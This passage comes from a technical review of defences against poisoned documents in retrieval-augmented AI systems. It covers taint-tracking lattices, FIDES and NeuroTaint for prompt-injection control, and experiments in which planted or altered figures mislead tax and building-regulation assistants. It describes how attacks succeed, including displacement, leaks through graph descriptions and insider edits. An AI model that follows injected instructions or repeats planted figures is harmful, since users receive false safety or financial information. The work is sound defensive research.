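The success rate stopped rising at 12.9%. Patil attributes this to the corroboration and claim-magnitude checks, arguing that they don't depend on the reference documents, but both checks compare a new document with the existing collection. They may flag many new documents regardless of the figures in them, in which case false documents in the collection would make little difference.

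For the second version, Patil varied how many of three registry sources were poisoned and measured the detection rate.

| Poisoned sources (out of three) | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| One | 83.3% |
| Two | 87.5% |
| All three | 45.8% |

Patil lists the case of two poisoned sources twice, once as 50% and once as 67%, although three sources can't be half poisoned. More surprisingly, the detection rate was slightly higher with two poisoned sources than with none.

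This is partly because the verdict rule requires an agreement fraction above 0.8, which the three sources in the registry reach only if all of them support the claim. A single dissenting source therefore triggers an alarm, whether it is right or wrong. Patil acknowledges that when the consensus is false, the system still detects the inconsistency but may flag the correct value. The 87.5% rate thus measures how often the software detected a disagreement, not how often it identified the false figure.

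Even the 45.8% in the bottom row needs an explanation, because no correct source was left to contradict the attack. The poisoned sources may have contained different false values, or the software may have compared the claim with a figure for some other quantity. The alarm would not lead the system to the right answer in either case.

A more useful test would measure how often the model receives the correct figure after the check. When one source is correct and two give the false figure of $15,500, the check marks the correct passage "suspicious" and takes $15,500 as the consensus. RAGShield's replacement rule would then remove the correct passage and give the model a forged one, but the table would still count the alarm as a detection.

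## What does it mean for taint to propagate through a retrieval pipeline?

When most of the reference data are false, comparing figures can't identify the false one. Taint tracking instead records where a text came from, regardless of its content. Software gives each document a label, such as "agency publication" or "public comment", and passes that label on to everything it computes from the document, including the final answer. A poor label on an answer means that text from an untrusted source may have influenced it, though the answer may still be correct.

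### Denning's lattice

The idea of taint propagation comes from work on keeping secrets. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, looked for rules that would stop a program from moving information from a secret file to a less secret one, even through a long chain of steps. Denning gave every file and variable a security class and wrote A → B if information in class A may flow into class B.

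This relation has to be a partial order. Information may always flow within a class, so A → A. If it may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C, because otherwise a program could get around a ban on A → C by sending the information through B. If information may flow both ways between two classes, one of them is redundant.

A value computed from two inputs also needs a class. If the inputs have classes A and B, Denning gave the value the join of the two, now usually written A ⊔ B. The join is the least upper bound, meaning that both A and B may flow into it, and it may flow into any other class that accepts both. A finite set of classes forms a lattice if it has such an order, a join for every pair and a lowest class.

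The same mathematics works for trust. The simplest version, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes, has only two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. The symbol ⊑ means "is at least as trusted as". The joins are

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

so combined data take the least trusted label among their inputs.

### RAGShield's rules and why taint never falls

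The first version of RAGShield has a lattice of eight labels, from "untainted" at the bottom to "adversarial" at the top. Patil gives four rules for passing them on:

- **Chunking:** taint(passage) = taint(document)
- **Embedding:** taint(embedding) = taint(passage)
- **Concatenation:** taint(context) = taint(passage 1) ⊔ … ⊔ taint(passage k)
- **Generation:** taint(answer) = taint(context) ⊔ taint(question)

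Under these rules, taint never falls. If a document or question s went into x, then t(s) ⊑ t(x), where t(x) is the label of x. The proof is by induction on the number of steps in the pipeline.

With no steps, x is s itself, and t(s) ⊑ t(s). Suppose the claim holds for everything the pipeline produces in up to n steps, and the next step produces x from the inputs y₁ to yₖ. The source s went into at least one of these inputs, say yᵢ, so t(s) ⊑ t(yᵢ). If the step is chunking or embedding, x has the same label as yᵢ. If it is concatenation or generation, the label of x is a join that includes t(yᵢ), and a join is an upper bound, so t(yᵢ) ⊑ t(x). In both cases t(yᵢ) ⊑ t(x), so t(s) ⊑ t(x).

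The proof requires the join to be an upper bound, but not the *least* upper bound. The theorem therefore rules out labels that are too good but allows labels that are needlessly bad, so a system that labelled every answer "adversarial" would also satisfy it.

### Two official passages and a public comment

Patil also sorts sources into five levels of trust: authoritative (1.0), official (0.8), institutional (0.6), public (0.3) and unknown (0.1). For simplicity, the example can use these levels as labels.

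Suppose somebody asks how large the standard deduction is. The retriever returns passages from two IRS publications and one public comment, and all three give $15,000. The system treats the question as fully trusted.

| Object | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Passage from the first IRS publication | Copied from the document | Official |
| Passage from the second IRS publication | Copied from the document | Official |
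| Passage from the public comment | Copied from the document | Public |
| Context | Official ⊔ official ⊔ public | Public |
| Answer | Public ⊔ authoritative | Public |

Two official passages support the answer, but it still gets the comment's label. Patil requires a trust level of at least 0.6 for financial questions, and this context has only 0.3. If the software checks the finished context, it refuses to answer. If it removes the comment before building the context, it can answer with the label "official".

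An answer's label also depends on the label of the question. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) treats users' messages as trusted by default. A designer might instead label questions "unknown", since anyone can type one into a public service. Every answer would then be labelled "unknown", whatever documents the system used.

### An altered document keeps its label

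Taint records where a text came from, not whether it is true. If an insider changes $15,000 to $15,500 in an IRS publication, its passages are still labeled "official". An answer that repeats the false figure gets the same label, while a public comment with the correct figure gets a worse one. The software has followed every rule, and the theorem still holds because it only compares later labels with the first one.

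Cross-checking can supply some of the missing evidence. Software can always lower a passage's trust label without breaking the theorem, so it could do this whenever a detector finds a contradiction. But one false document contradicts every genuine one, so an attacker could use it to taint them all.

### When every answer is tainted

Suppose one passage in five is untrusted and the retriever picks passages independently of their labels. An answer drawn from k passages then remains trusted with probability 0.8^k, which is 51% for three passages, 11% for ten and 1% for twenty. Once nearly every answer is labeled untrusted, the label no longer helps anyone decide which answers to check.

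Part of the problem is that software can't see which passages a language model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls propagating labels through language models an open problem, and notes that for now a system can only assume every input influenced the output. Coarse labels add to the problem. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for AI agents that tracks labels, has one label for all the contents of a file. It also adds the label of a file that a program opened but never read.

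In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how labels spread in simulated teams of AI agents. Each agent kept the most restrictive label it had met, much as a chatbot might keep a tainted conversation history. They measured the share of actions that introduced a restrictive label or took place under one. In teams of five agents with 20 actions, four of which introduced such a label, sending all messages through a central agent raised this share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout with direct links. They concluded that a better layout helps but can't prevent the spread, so a system also needs a way to lower labels. Their simulation contained no language model, so it shows the effect of the joining rule but doesn't measure how much the inputs influenced each other.

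A more detailed label can preserve some information. Costa and colleagues describe labels that list everyone who could have written to the data, where the join of two labels is the union of their lists. The answer in the example would then have the label {IRS, commenter} instead of "public". A reviewer would at least know where to look, although the list still grows with every source.

Another option is to identify which inputs influenced the output. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much the model's output probabilities shift after small changes to the embeddings of a text span. Costa and colleagues cite a method that identifies the influential messages and regenerates the response from those alone. In the tax example, the system could drop the comment and regenerate the answer from the two IRS passages. It could then label the new answer "official" because that answer contains nothing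 from the comment.

### Displacement

An untrusted document can affect an answer without entering the model's context. Suppose a retriever keeps the top three passages, which are official passages A, B and C, in that order, and only C gives this year's deduction. An attacker publishes a comment that ranks second, pushing C to fourth. A filter then removes the comment because it is untrusted, so the model reads only A and B. Its answer is labeled "official", even though the attacker has kept the correct figure out of the prompt.

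Denning described the same effect in ordinary programs. In the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", the value of b afterwards can reveal whether a was zero, even if the program skipped the assignment. Denning called this an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow that occurs when a program copies data. RAGShield's rules cover only explicit flows.

Some systems track implicit flows by labelling decisions as well as data. In *SPA* (2026), which checks an AI agent's plan before running it, every step inside an "if" statement inherits the label of the condition. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves noninterference for a small programming language for agents, which roughly means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the trusted outputs. RAGShield's rules don't guarantee this, since the attacker's comment changed an answer labelled "official".

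A rule that gives each output the worst label among its inputs would be useless if applied directly to retrieval. Whether a passage ranks in the top three depends on the scores of all the other documents, so every result would inherit the worst label in the corpus. It is simpler to exclude untrusted documents before ranking, so that they can't displace trusted ones.

At its standard setting, RAGShield makes displacement harder by multiplying each passage's similarity to the question by its trust level. A public comment can score at most 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, so it can't outrank an official passage with a similarity above 0.375. However, this doesn't protect against an insider who adds new passages to an official publication, and it favours a vaguely relevant official passage over a highly relevant comment.

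### When may corroboration lower a label?

Patil designed, but did not implement, a step that lets agreement among sources improve a document's label. For a document without a cryptographic signature, trust is at most 0.5 if the software has verified only its web address, and at most 0.6 if the software has also stored a fingerprint of the text. If several official sources support the document, the limit rises to 0.8, the level of an agency publication.

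Such a step, which security researchers call endorsement, is an exception to the theorem because it can give a document a better label than its source has. It is often unnecessary. If an IRS publication gives the same figure as a public comment, the system can answer from the IRS publication and ignore the comment. Endorsement helps only when no single source is trusted enough but several together might be. The lattice's join operation doesn't raise the label when sources agree, so the join of three "institutional" labels is still "institutional".

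To be safe, the software should lower the taint only of individual claims that match official sources in value, unit and year. A forged copy of an IRS publication with one altered figure would match official sources everywhere else, so lowering the taint of the whole document would also lower the taint of the false figure.

The step also needs an explicit assumption about the attacker. Suppose the software endorses a claim when k sources agree on it. If the attacker controls fewer than k of them, at least one gave the figure independently of the attacker. This works only if "source" means a separately controlled publisher, because one person can post any number of comments. A source also must not count if it is trusted because the others endorsed it, or two weak sources could endorse each other. The software has to record which documents supported the claim and withdraw the endorsement if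 one of them changes.

Even with all these conditions, endorsement only shows that the attacker didn't invent the figure, which may still be out of date.

### A leak through the graph descriptions

The proof covers only the operations that have a rule. A system that processes text in some other way can lose the labels, as happened in He's study of building regulations. One defence in the study kept a passage out of the prompt if its document wasn't on a list of approved files. But LightRAG also builds a graph from its documents, and a language model writes short descriptions of the entities and relations in it. LightRAG merges descriptions from several documents and adds them to the prompt. The merged text had no record of its sources, so the filter couldn't act on it.

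He found the leak with a genuine document, a 2026 amendment to the official fire safety guidance. He wrote 20 questions that depended on the amendment and ran them three times in each of three conditions, always with the filter on.

| Amendment | On the approved list | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the system | – | 3 of 20 |
| In the system | No, so the filter withheld its passages | 17 of 20 |
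| In the system | Yes | 16 of 20 |

The filter did not seem to hurt performance, since the system did as well with the passages withheld as with the document approved (a difference of one question is well within chance). To find out why, He captured 48 prompts from the filtered condition, three for each of the 16 questions where the amendment had distinctive wording. That wording was absent from the passages in every prompt, but it appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions. It did not appear in any of 48 prompts from the system without the amendment.

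Planted text took the same route. He captured three prompts for each of two poisoned questions, and all six contained the false claim in the graph descriptions but not in the passages. When this filter was the only defence in the main experiment, five of 216 answers still counted as successful attacks, and none of the five cited a planted passage.

The missing rule is easy to write:

taint(description) = taint(document 1) ⊔ … ⊔ taint(document n)

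If the description of an escape stair combines official guidance with an unapproved document, the whole description becomes unapproved, and the filter would remove the official content too. The software could instead keep a separate description for each source. He recommends checking documents before the system indexes them, so that unapproved text never enters the graph.

Either repair would also show how many correct answers the filter really loses. The score without the amendment was 3 out of 20, which suggests that a filter with no leak would have lost most of the correct answers until somebody approved the document.

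### FIDES: enforcing labels while the system runs

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses labels to control AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to send email or make payments. The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the agent reads. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

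FIDES checks the labels before the agent acts. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. Once an ordinary agent has read the emails, its whole context is untrusted, and a strict policy would stop it from sending anything. FIDES avoids this in four steps:

1. It stores the untrusted emails in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
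2. The main model asks a second, isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents.
3. FIDES stores the summary in another variable with the label "untrusted".
4. The main model sends the contents of that variable to the colleague without reading them.

The emails can still influence the summary, though not which tool the agent uses or who receives the message. Costa and colleagues note that an email could contain instructions to leave the summary empty, and that a stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted.

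The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. An ordinary agent fell for 152 injected instructions without label checks, but with the checks, neither it nor FIDES fell for any, by the researchers' own count. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
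|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Checks cut the ordinary agent's average task completion rate from 84% to 42%. Much of this drop came from over-tainting, because reading one untrusted item blocked many later actions. Hiding such items in variables raised the average to 50% but made results on travel tasks worse, partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

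We can learn little from these results about altered figures. FIDES, as tested, checks only tool use and treats answers to the user as harmless, so it would let an assistant report a $15,500 deduction that it read on an untrusted page. The count of successful attacks also excludes some that changed only the text of a message. Costa and colleagues explain that a designer can check answers too, and *SPA* checks each item before displaying it. In a RAG system, though, such a policy would block every answer that drew on an untrusted passage.

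FIDES also has a form of endorsement that would be unsafe for facts. It can restrict the isolated model's output to a yes or no, or to a choice from a short list, and a policy may then accept the output as an exception. This makes sense against prompt injection, because an attacker can't fit instructions into a yes or no. But a short output can still be false, whether it is a "yes" to "Am I eligible for this credit?" or a five-digit deduction.

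### NeuroTaint: reconstructing the flow afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that examines an agent's log after the agent has run to determine whether untrusted text influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email or writing a report. NeuroTaint stores labels with any text the agent saves, so it can follow a document that the agent reads on one day and uses on another.

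For each action, NeuroTaint first looks for traces of the untrusted text. It searches for a unique marker it added to the source, then for shared strings, and then for similar embeddings, both for the whole source and for parts of it. If it finds nothing, it checks for implicit flows by replacing the source with a neutral placeholder and prompting a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

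Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text is supposed to reach or influence the action. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES that flagged an action if a path led to it from an untrusted source.

| System | Flows found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
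| NeuroTaint | 187 of 200 | 16 of 200 | 92.1% | 93.5% | 0.928 |
| FIDES baseline | 108 of 200 | 106 of 200 | 50.5% | 54.0% | 0.522 |

The baseline, FIDES, did no better than chance, but the comparison is not entirely fair. FIDES is designed to block actions that untrusted text *could* have influenced, and TaintBench counts such a block as a false alarm if the text had no actual influence. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. That looks more like a problem with connecting it to those frameworks than a weakness of taint tracking. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that tests only whether an action was unsafe, both systems had an F1 score above 0.99.

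NeuroTaint's results also depend on the agent's model. Recall fell from 93.5% with GPT-4.1-mini, the model used in the main test, to 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to the stronger model's refusal to carry out some of the attacks. The benchmark still counts those scenarios as flows, so the lower figure doesn't mean that NeuroTaint missed 45% of the flows that took place.

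NeuroTaint would have difficulty tracing an altered tax figure. Most of its false alarms came from scenarios where the output resembled the untrusted text in topic or contained facts the model already knew. In a tax service, nearly all the documents resemble the answer. If the log contained an IRS passage and an untrusted copy with a different figure, the embedding of the answer would be almost equally similar to both. NeuroTaint would probably report a flow from the copy whichever passage the model had used. It would then skip the placeholder test, which is the most likely to give the right result, because that test runs only if the other tests detect no flow.

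An audit after the fact also comes too late for the person who has already read the answer. But if an agency discovers in March that somebody altered a publication in January, it can still use a log of which passages went into which answers to find the people who may have received the false figure and send them a correction.

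## How many alterations do the detectors catch in real documents?

An official document keeps its trust label after an insider alters it, so a system has to detect the alteration from the text itself. Test results vary widely. Patil reports that RAGShield caught all 430 alterations to figures in tax publications. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested another detector on general-knowledge texts, and it missed all 15 documents in which they had swapped names or numbers. Much of the difference comes from which alterations each test included and whether another document still contained the original fact.

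### 63 false documents among Wikipedia passages

The first version of RAGShield, which compared embeddings, let no attack through in its main test. Patil added 63 false documents to 500 Wikipedia passages and asked 200 questions from Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the attacks succeeded. RAGShield's signature check rejects documents without a valid cryptographic signature. RAGDefender removes retrieved passages that look unusual. Patil tested simplified versions of RAGDefender and RobustRAG.

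| False documents | No defence | Signature check alone | RAGDefender | RobustRAG | RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 with no signature | 13.0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 with forged signatures | 8.0 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 from an insider | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 with text hidden from human readers | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 from an attacker who knew the checks | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 | 0 |

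Even without a defence, each group of attack documents succeeded on only 16 to 26 of the 200 questions (8% to 13%), compared with more than 90% for PoisonedRAG. Some of the 200 were ordinary questions that no attack targeted. Including them lowers the success rate, but also makes RAGShield's result look more certain than it is. Patil gives a 95% interval of 0% to 1.9%, as if each group had 200 chances to succeed. The insider's documents succeeded on 16 questions without a defence. If those were the only questions on which they could succeed, zero successes against RAGShield would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

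The detectors may also have caught the false documents because of their topic. Patil describes all of them as fabricated government information, such as wrong tax deductions and benefit amounts. Most Wikipedia passages are about other subjects, so a document about tax credits would have few close neighbours and a low similarity to the average. The corroboration and claim-magnitude checks could flag it for that reason alone, and they would then flag a genuine tax publication too.

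The paper's descriptions aren't enough to settle this. The paper also describes government documents made from templates and an attacker who wrote text close to the existing passages. A better test would add genuine government documents on the same subjects and count how many the checks flag.

Patil varied the thresholds of these two checks, one from 0.50 to 0.90 and the other from 0.55 to 0.90. The attack success rate and the false alarm rate both stayed at 0%, which Patil takes as a sign that the checks back each other up. But the false documents may have been so unlike the others that any threshold would separate them, or the contradiction check, whose thresholds stayed fixed, may have flagged them all. When Patil instead edited existing passages in place, which preserved their topic, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded.

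### 430 altered tax figures

Patil made five alterations to each of 86 figures in the five IRS publications (2,742 passages), for a total of 430. The second version of RAGShield, which compares extracted figures, caught all of them. The detector that used only embeddings missed 81.6%.

This result supports the argument that software should compare the numbers themselves. It is weaker evidence of how many alterations a tax agency would catch, because the test favoured RAGShield in several ways.

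Patil attacked only figures that appeared in at least two passages, so a correct copy was available for comparison. These attacks covered 86 of the 199 distinct claim keys in the five publications (43%). An attacker could choose one of the other 113, which Patil did not test.

Patil also chose the figures from claims that the extractor had already found. This excluded most cases where the extractor fails to read a figure or gives it the wrong key. Such failures probably explain why detection was only 83.3% in Patil's separate test with three correct sources.

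All five publications come from one agency, and two passages that give the same figure may even be in the same publication. In that case, an insider who can edit one passage can edit the other. The test therefore shows that RAGShield can compare copies of a figure, but not that an agency's copies would survive an attack.

The 430 alterations also provide less evidence than 430 independent trials would. Once the software has matched two claims, it detects a difference of $1 as easily as one of $1,000, so it will usually catch all five changes to a figure or miss all five. Patil's interval for the attack success rate runs from 0% to 1%, but with 86 independent trials instead of 430, the upper limit would be about 4%.

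The largest gap is that Patil did not measure false alarms on the same publications, only on Wikipedia passages without government figures, where the software had nothing to compare. Some claim keys may combine several genuine amounts. If they do, software that flags every disagreement will flag genuine figures as well as the altered one.

Patil also adds up the size of every change to estimate that RAGShield prevented $243,309 of harm. Most of that total follows from the design of the test, because four of the five changes added $1, $100, $500 and $1,000 to each of the 86 figures. Those additions come to $137,686 whichever figures Patil chose.

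### Comparisons with other defences

Patil compared RAGShield with other defences in a separate test, using 1,012 synthetic passages and 100 attacks. TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and removes the group that looks suspicious, and RAGPart defends the retrieval step. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Insider's changes to amounts | Changes of one unit, in place | Outdated values | All attacks |
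|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | 98.0 | 100 | 54.2 | 88 |
| TrustRAG | 90.2 | 84.0 | 91.7 | 89 |
| RAGPart | 100 | 100 | 58.3 | 90 |
| Embeddings only | 96.1 | 100 | 20.8 | 79 |
| RAGShield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The embedding-only detector caught most of the outdated values because those attacks also changed the year in the text from 2025 to 2024. It caught 18.6% on the IRS publications, where the fifth change altered only the amount.

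The figures for the other defences are not reliable, because Patil rewrote each defence from its published description. RobustRAG, as Xiang and colleagues designed it, doesn't analyse embeddings, yet Patil writes that the new versions preserve the originals' core principle of "embedding-level analysis". RobustRAG's success against an altered figure depends on how many passages give the correct one, and Patil's 88% doesn't measure that. In the earlier test of the first RAGShield, Patil's simplified RobustRAG let through at most 0.5% of attacks.

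### 150 questions about building regulations

He measured more of what a user would experience, including wrong answers, refusals and accuracy on unattacked questions. He registered the hypotheses, statistical tests and pass marks on 4 October 2026, before running any attacks, which made it harder to choose favourable criteria afterwards.

The corpus consisted of two real documents: a combined volume of the UK government's guidance on building regulations and a manual that explains them. LightRAG divided the documents into 850 passages and built a graph with 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. A DeepSeek model wrote the answers. The attacker could add documents but not edit existing ones, so the study didn't test in-place alteration.

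He wrote 150 questions, of which 120 had numeric answers and 30 required an explanation. The answers to 93 of the 150 directly affected the safety of life. For each question, He recorded the values that a correct answer must contain and a false value for the attacker to plant.

An attack succeeded only if the answer met all three of these conditions:

- It contained none of the required values.
- It contained the attacker's value.
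- It was not a refusal.

If the correct width of a stair is 800 mm and the attacker plants 700 mm, an answer of 700 mm counts as a success for the attacker. An answer of 750 mm, or one that mentions both 800 mm and 700 mm, does not. He asked each question three times and, in the main tests, counted an attack as successful if at least two of the answers met the conditions.

The main text attack used passages that repeated the question word for word and then gave the false value in a paragraph that resembled official guidance. With five such passages per question and no defence, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%). The correct value was missing from about 60% of the answers, often without the attacker's value replacing it, so the success rate understates the damage.

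Planting more passages made the attack more effective, although five passages from one attacker are no better evidence than one. Increasing the number from one to five raised the success rate from 16.0% to 21.8% on one half of the questions and from 10.7% to 26.7% on the other half. The model already cited the planted passage every time when there was only one, but with five, the attacker's share of the cited references rose from about 22% to 42%.

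Another attack targeted LightRAG's graph. Each passage made a conflicting claim about where a rule applies, using something that appears in two parts of the regulations, such as hot water. He had predicted that this would work better than the text attack, but it succeeded on only 22 of the 150 questions. He counted seven questions as failures because the attacker had nothing suitable to target.

The scoring rule missed a third kind of attack. He forged three amendment notices, one of which raised the minimum width of a stair from 800 mm to 900 mm. All 18 answers repeated the forged value and the claim that it had replaced the old one. A reader would have followed the forged value, but none of the answers counted as a success for the attacker because they also mentioned the genuine value as the earlier requirement.

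### Eight combinations of defences

He tested three defences, alone and in every combination:

- **Provenance filter:** This lowers the rank of passages that don't come from a list of approved documents.
- **Graph check:** This removes relations from the graph if their numbers conflict with a fixed table of official values.
- **NLI check:** This compares each sentence of the answer with the documents it cites. If they don't support the sentence, the system withholds the answer and tells the user to consult the original text.

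For these tests, He used the graph attack on 72 questions and did not attack the other 78. The results in the table are percentages, with refusals counted as wrong answers.

| Defences | Attack success | Refusals, attacked questions | Correct, attacked questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Provenance | 2.3 | 0 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
| Graph | 16.7 | 0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
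| NLI | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Provenance and graph | 1.9 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| Provenance and NLI | 0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Graph and NLI | 4.6 | 68.5 | 6.9 | 17.9 |
| All three | 0 | 79.6 | 16.7 | 23.1 |

He had set the limit for the attack success rate at half the undefended rate or 10%, whichever was lower, which came to 7.9%. Every defended combination met this limit except the graph check alone, but the four that included the NLI check did so by refusing most questions. The full defence had an attack success rate of 0%, but it answered only one in six attacked questions correctly, far fewer than with no defence.

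The NLI check was no better at stopping attacks than random refusals would have been. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded in 15.7% of answers. Withholding 72.2% of answers at random would have reduced that to about 4.4% of all answers, and the NLI check reduced it to 4.6%.

In this experiment, the NLI model never classified anything as a contradiction. Every answer that the system withheld had received a neutral verdict on at least one sentence. The design made this likely, because LightRAG cites whole files and the software therefore compared each sentence with many unrelated passages. It also withheld any answer unless the model found support for every sentence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an NLI model could have recognised the false claims if given the right passages.

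The provenance filter worked much better. It gave each passage from an approved document 2 points for trust and each planted passage −1. This left the order of the approved passages unchanged but ranked the planted ones too low to reach the model. In a later run with all three defences, LightRAG retrieved about 55 planted passages per attacked question, and none reached the model. Accuracy on the attacked questions doubled to about the level He measured without an attack.

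This success doesn't show that false figures can be detected, because the filter didn't examine what the passages claimed. The filter would have given an unapproved but truthful document the same low score. The few attacks that still succeeded probably used the leak through the graph descriptions, which the filter didn't cover.

Besides trust, the filter checked whether different search methods found the same passage. He tested two versions of this rule on questions without an attack. One left accuracy unchanged, and the other reduced it by 32 percentage points.

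Of the three, the graph check is the most similar to RAGShield because it compares numbers with trusted values. Adding it changed accuracy on the attacked questions by −2.8 to +2.8 points, depending on the other defences. The undefended system's accuracy varied more than that between repeated runs, from 38.9% to 47.2%, so the check had no measurable effect.

He gives several reasons. The table covered only about half the questions. The attack mostly made false claims about where a rule applied, which a table of numbers can't contradict. And even when the check removed a relation from the graph, the model still read the planted passage.

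Testing every combination showed that the defences interfered with one another. The provenance filter added 43.5 points to accuracy on attacked questions when used alone, but only 14.8 when the NLI check was also active. With both active, the filter removed the planted passages and the NLI check mainly withheld correct answers. Adding up the gains from testing each defence separately would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit of combining them.

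He repeated the experiment twice after correcting errors in the NLI and graph checks, and the pattern stayed the same. The provenance filter alone gave 83.8% and 84.3% accuracy on attacked questions, compared with 43.1% and 44.9% without a defence.

The study is a master's thesis about one system, with one model and a small, carefully selected corpus. He both wrote the questions and analysed the results. A second language model judged 58 answers to the explanatory questions and agreed with He's scoring rule on 50, but it didn't check the numeric answers. He also didn't test the eight combinations against the text attack, which was more successful than the graph attack.

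### What if no other document contains the fact?

Giri and colleagues built a detector that combines a comparison of sources with a search for signs of tampering. It gives each answer and its retrieved documents a trust score:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how well the documents support the answer, and C measures how well they agree with one another. P is the estimated probability of poisoning, based on signs such as phrases meant to override the model's instructions, odd formatting, and contradictions within a document. The detector flags the answer if T is below 0.5.

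In this formula, even strong signs of poisoning can lower T by only 0.25. Giri and colleagues therefore reduce T further when P exceeds 0.7. For example, if P is 0.9 and T is 0.59, they multiply T by 0.733, which lowers it to 0.43, and the detector flags the answer.

The largest term, F, does not help detect an altered figure. If the model repeats "$15,500" from an altered passage, the passage fully supports the answer, so F is high. When Giri and colleagues used F alone, it detected none of the poisoned samples.

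The tests used short answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and 40 rules for writing secure software. Altering 30% of the documents gave 15 poisoned samples in each TruthfulQA test and 12 in each test with the coding rules. The table shows the percentage of these samples that the detector caught when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers.

| Alteration | TruthfulQA | Secure-coding rules |
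|---|---|---|
| Added instruction to the model | 100 | 100 |
| Added contradictory statement | 53.3 | 0 |
| Misleading qualification | 20.0 | 0 |
| Swapped name or number | 0 | 58.3 |
| Mixture of these | 40.0 | 8.3 |

The detector reliably caught only the added instructions, which contain recognisable phrases. It missed every coding rule that Giri and colleagues had weakened by adding a misleading qualification, an edit that could make an insecure practice sound acceptable.

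Swapped values most closely resemble an altered tax figure. Each TruthfulQA document answered a different question, so probably no other document stated the original fact. Retrieving five documents instead of three made no difference to the mixed attacks. The coding rules overlap more than the TruthfulQA documents, and Giri and colleagues think changing a value there created contradictions between documents. If so, the contrast fits the results on tax publications, where every altered figure had a correct copy.

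Even in the coding rules, most of the samples that the detector flagged for swapped values were unaltered. Its precision of 29.2% implies that it caught seven of the 12 alterations and wrongly flagged 17 of the 68 unaltered samples, or 25%.

A test can also overstate the number of misses. Giri and colleagues counted a sample as poisoned if its source document had changed, even when the retriever didn't return that document. A related problem is that a simple rule can't alter a passage with no suitable number or name, so Fasolino recorded which requested edits the software had carried out.

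Each test had only 12 or 15 poisoned samples, so the percentages are imprecise. For the 15 swapped values, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 0% to 20.4%. A second run with newly generated answers appears to have caught one of the swapped values.

The overall accuracy on the mixed TruthfulQA attacks was 91%, only six points higher than accepting every sample would have scored, because 85 of the 100 samples were sound. On FEVER, the detector's accuracy was 73%, which is worse than accepting every sample.

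False alarms depended on the model that wrote the answers. In the mixed TruthfulQA test, Llama 3.3 70B's answers triggered none, while Qwen 3.5 35B's triggered false alarms on 21 to 23 of the 85 sound samples. Qwen wrote longer and more cautious answers, and the NLI model found less support for those in the documents, so a change in writing style was enough to make sound answers look suspicious.

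### Contaminated evidence for fact-checkers

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) describes a larger experiment on systems that fact-check claims. It used two collections of web evidence, RAWFC with about 248,000 sentences and LIAR-RAW with about 627,000. For each claim in the training data, a language model wrote five false but fluent sentences, such as ones that cited invented authorities or denied that any evidence existed. These made up 3.1% of the sentences in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW, but up to 35.2% of the sentences the system retrieved.

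Their detector, GLAD, starts with the 20 sentences most relevant to a claim. It compares each sentence's embedding and wording with those of the others, and discards the ten that differ most from the rest. The table shows F1 scores for the complete fact-checker, averaged over five runs with each of two embedding models, Nomic and Qwen.

| Collection and embedding model | Clean evidence | Contaminated | RAGDefender | TrustRAG | GLAD |
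|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.545 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.201 | 0.236 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.239 |

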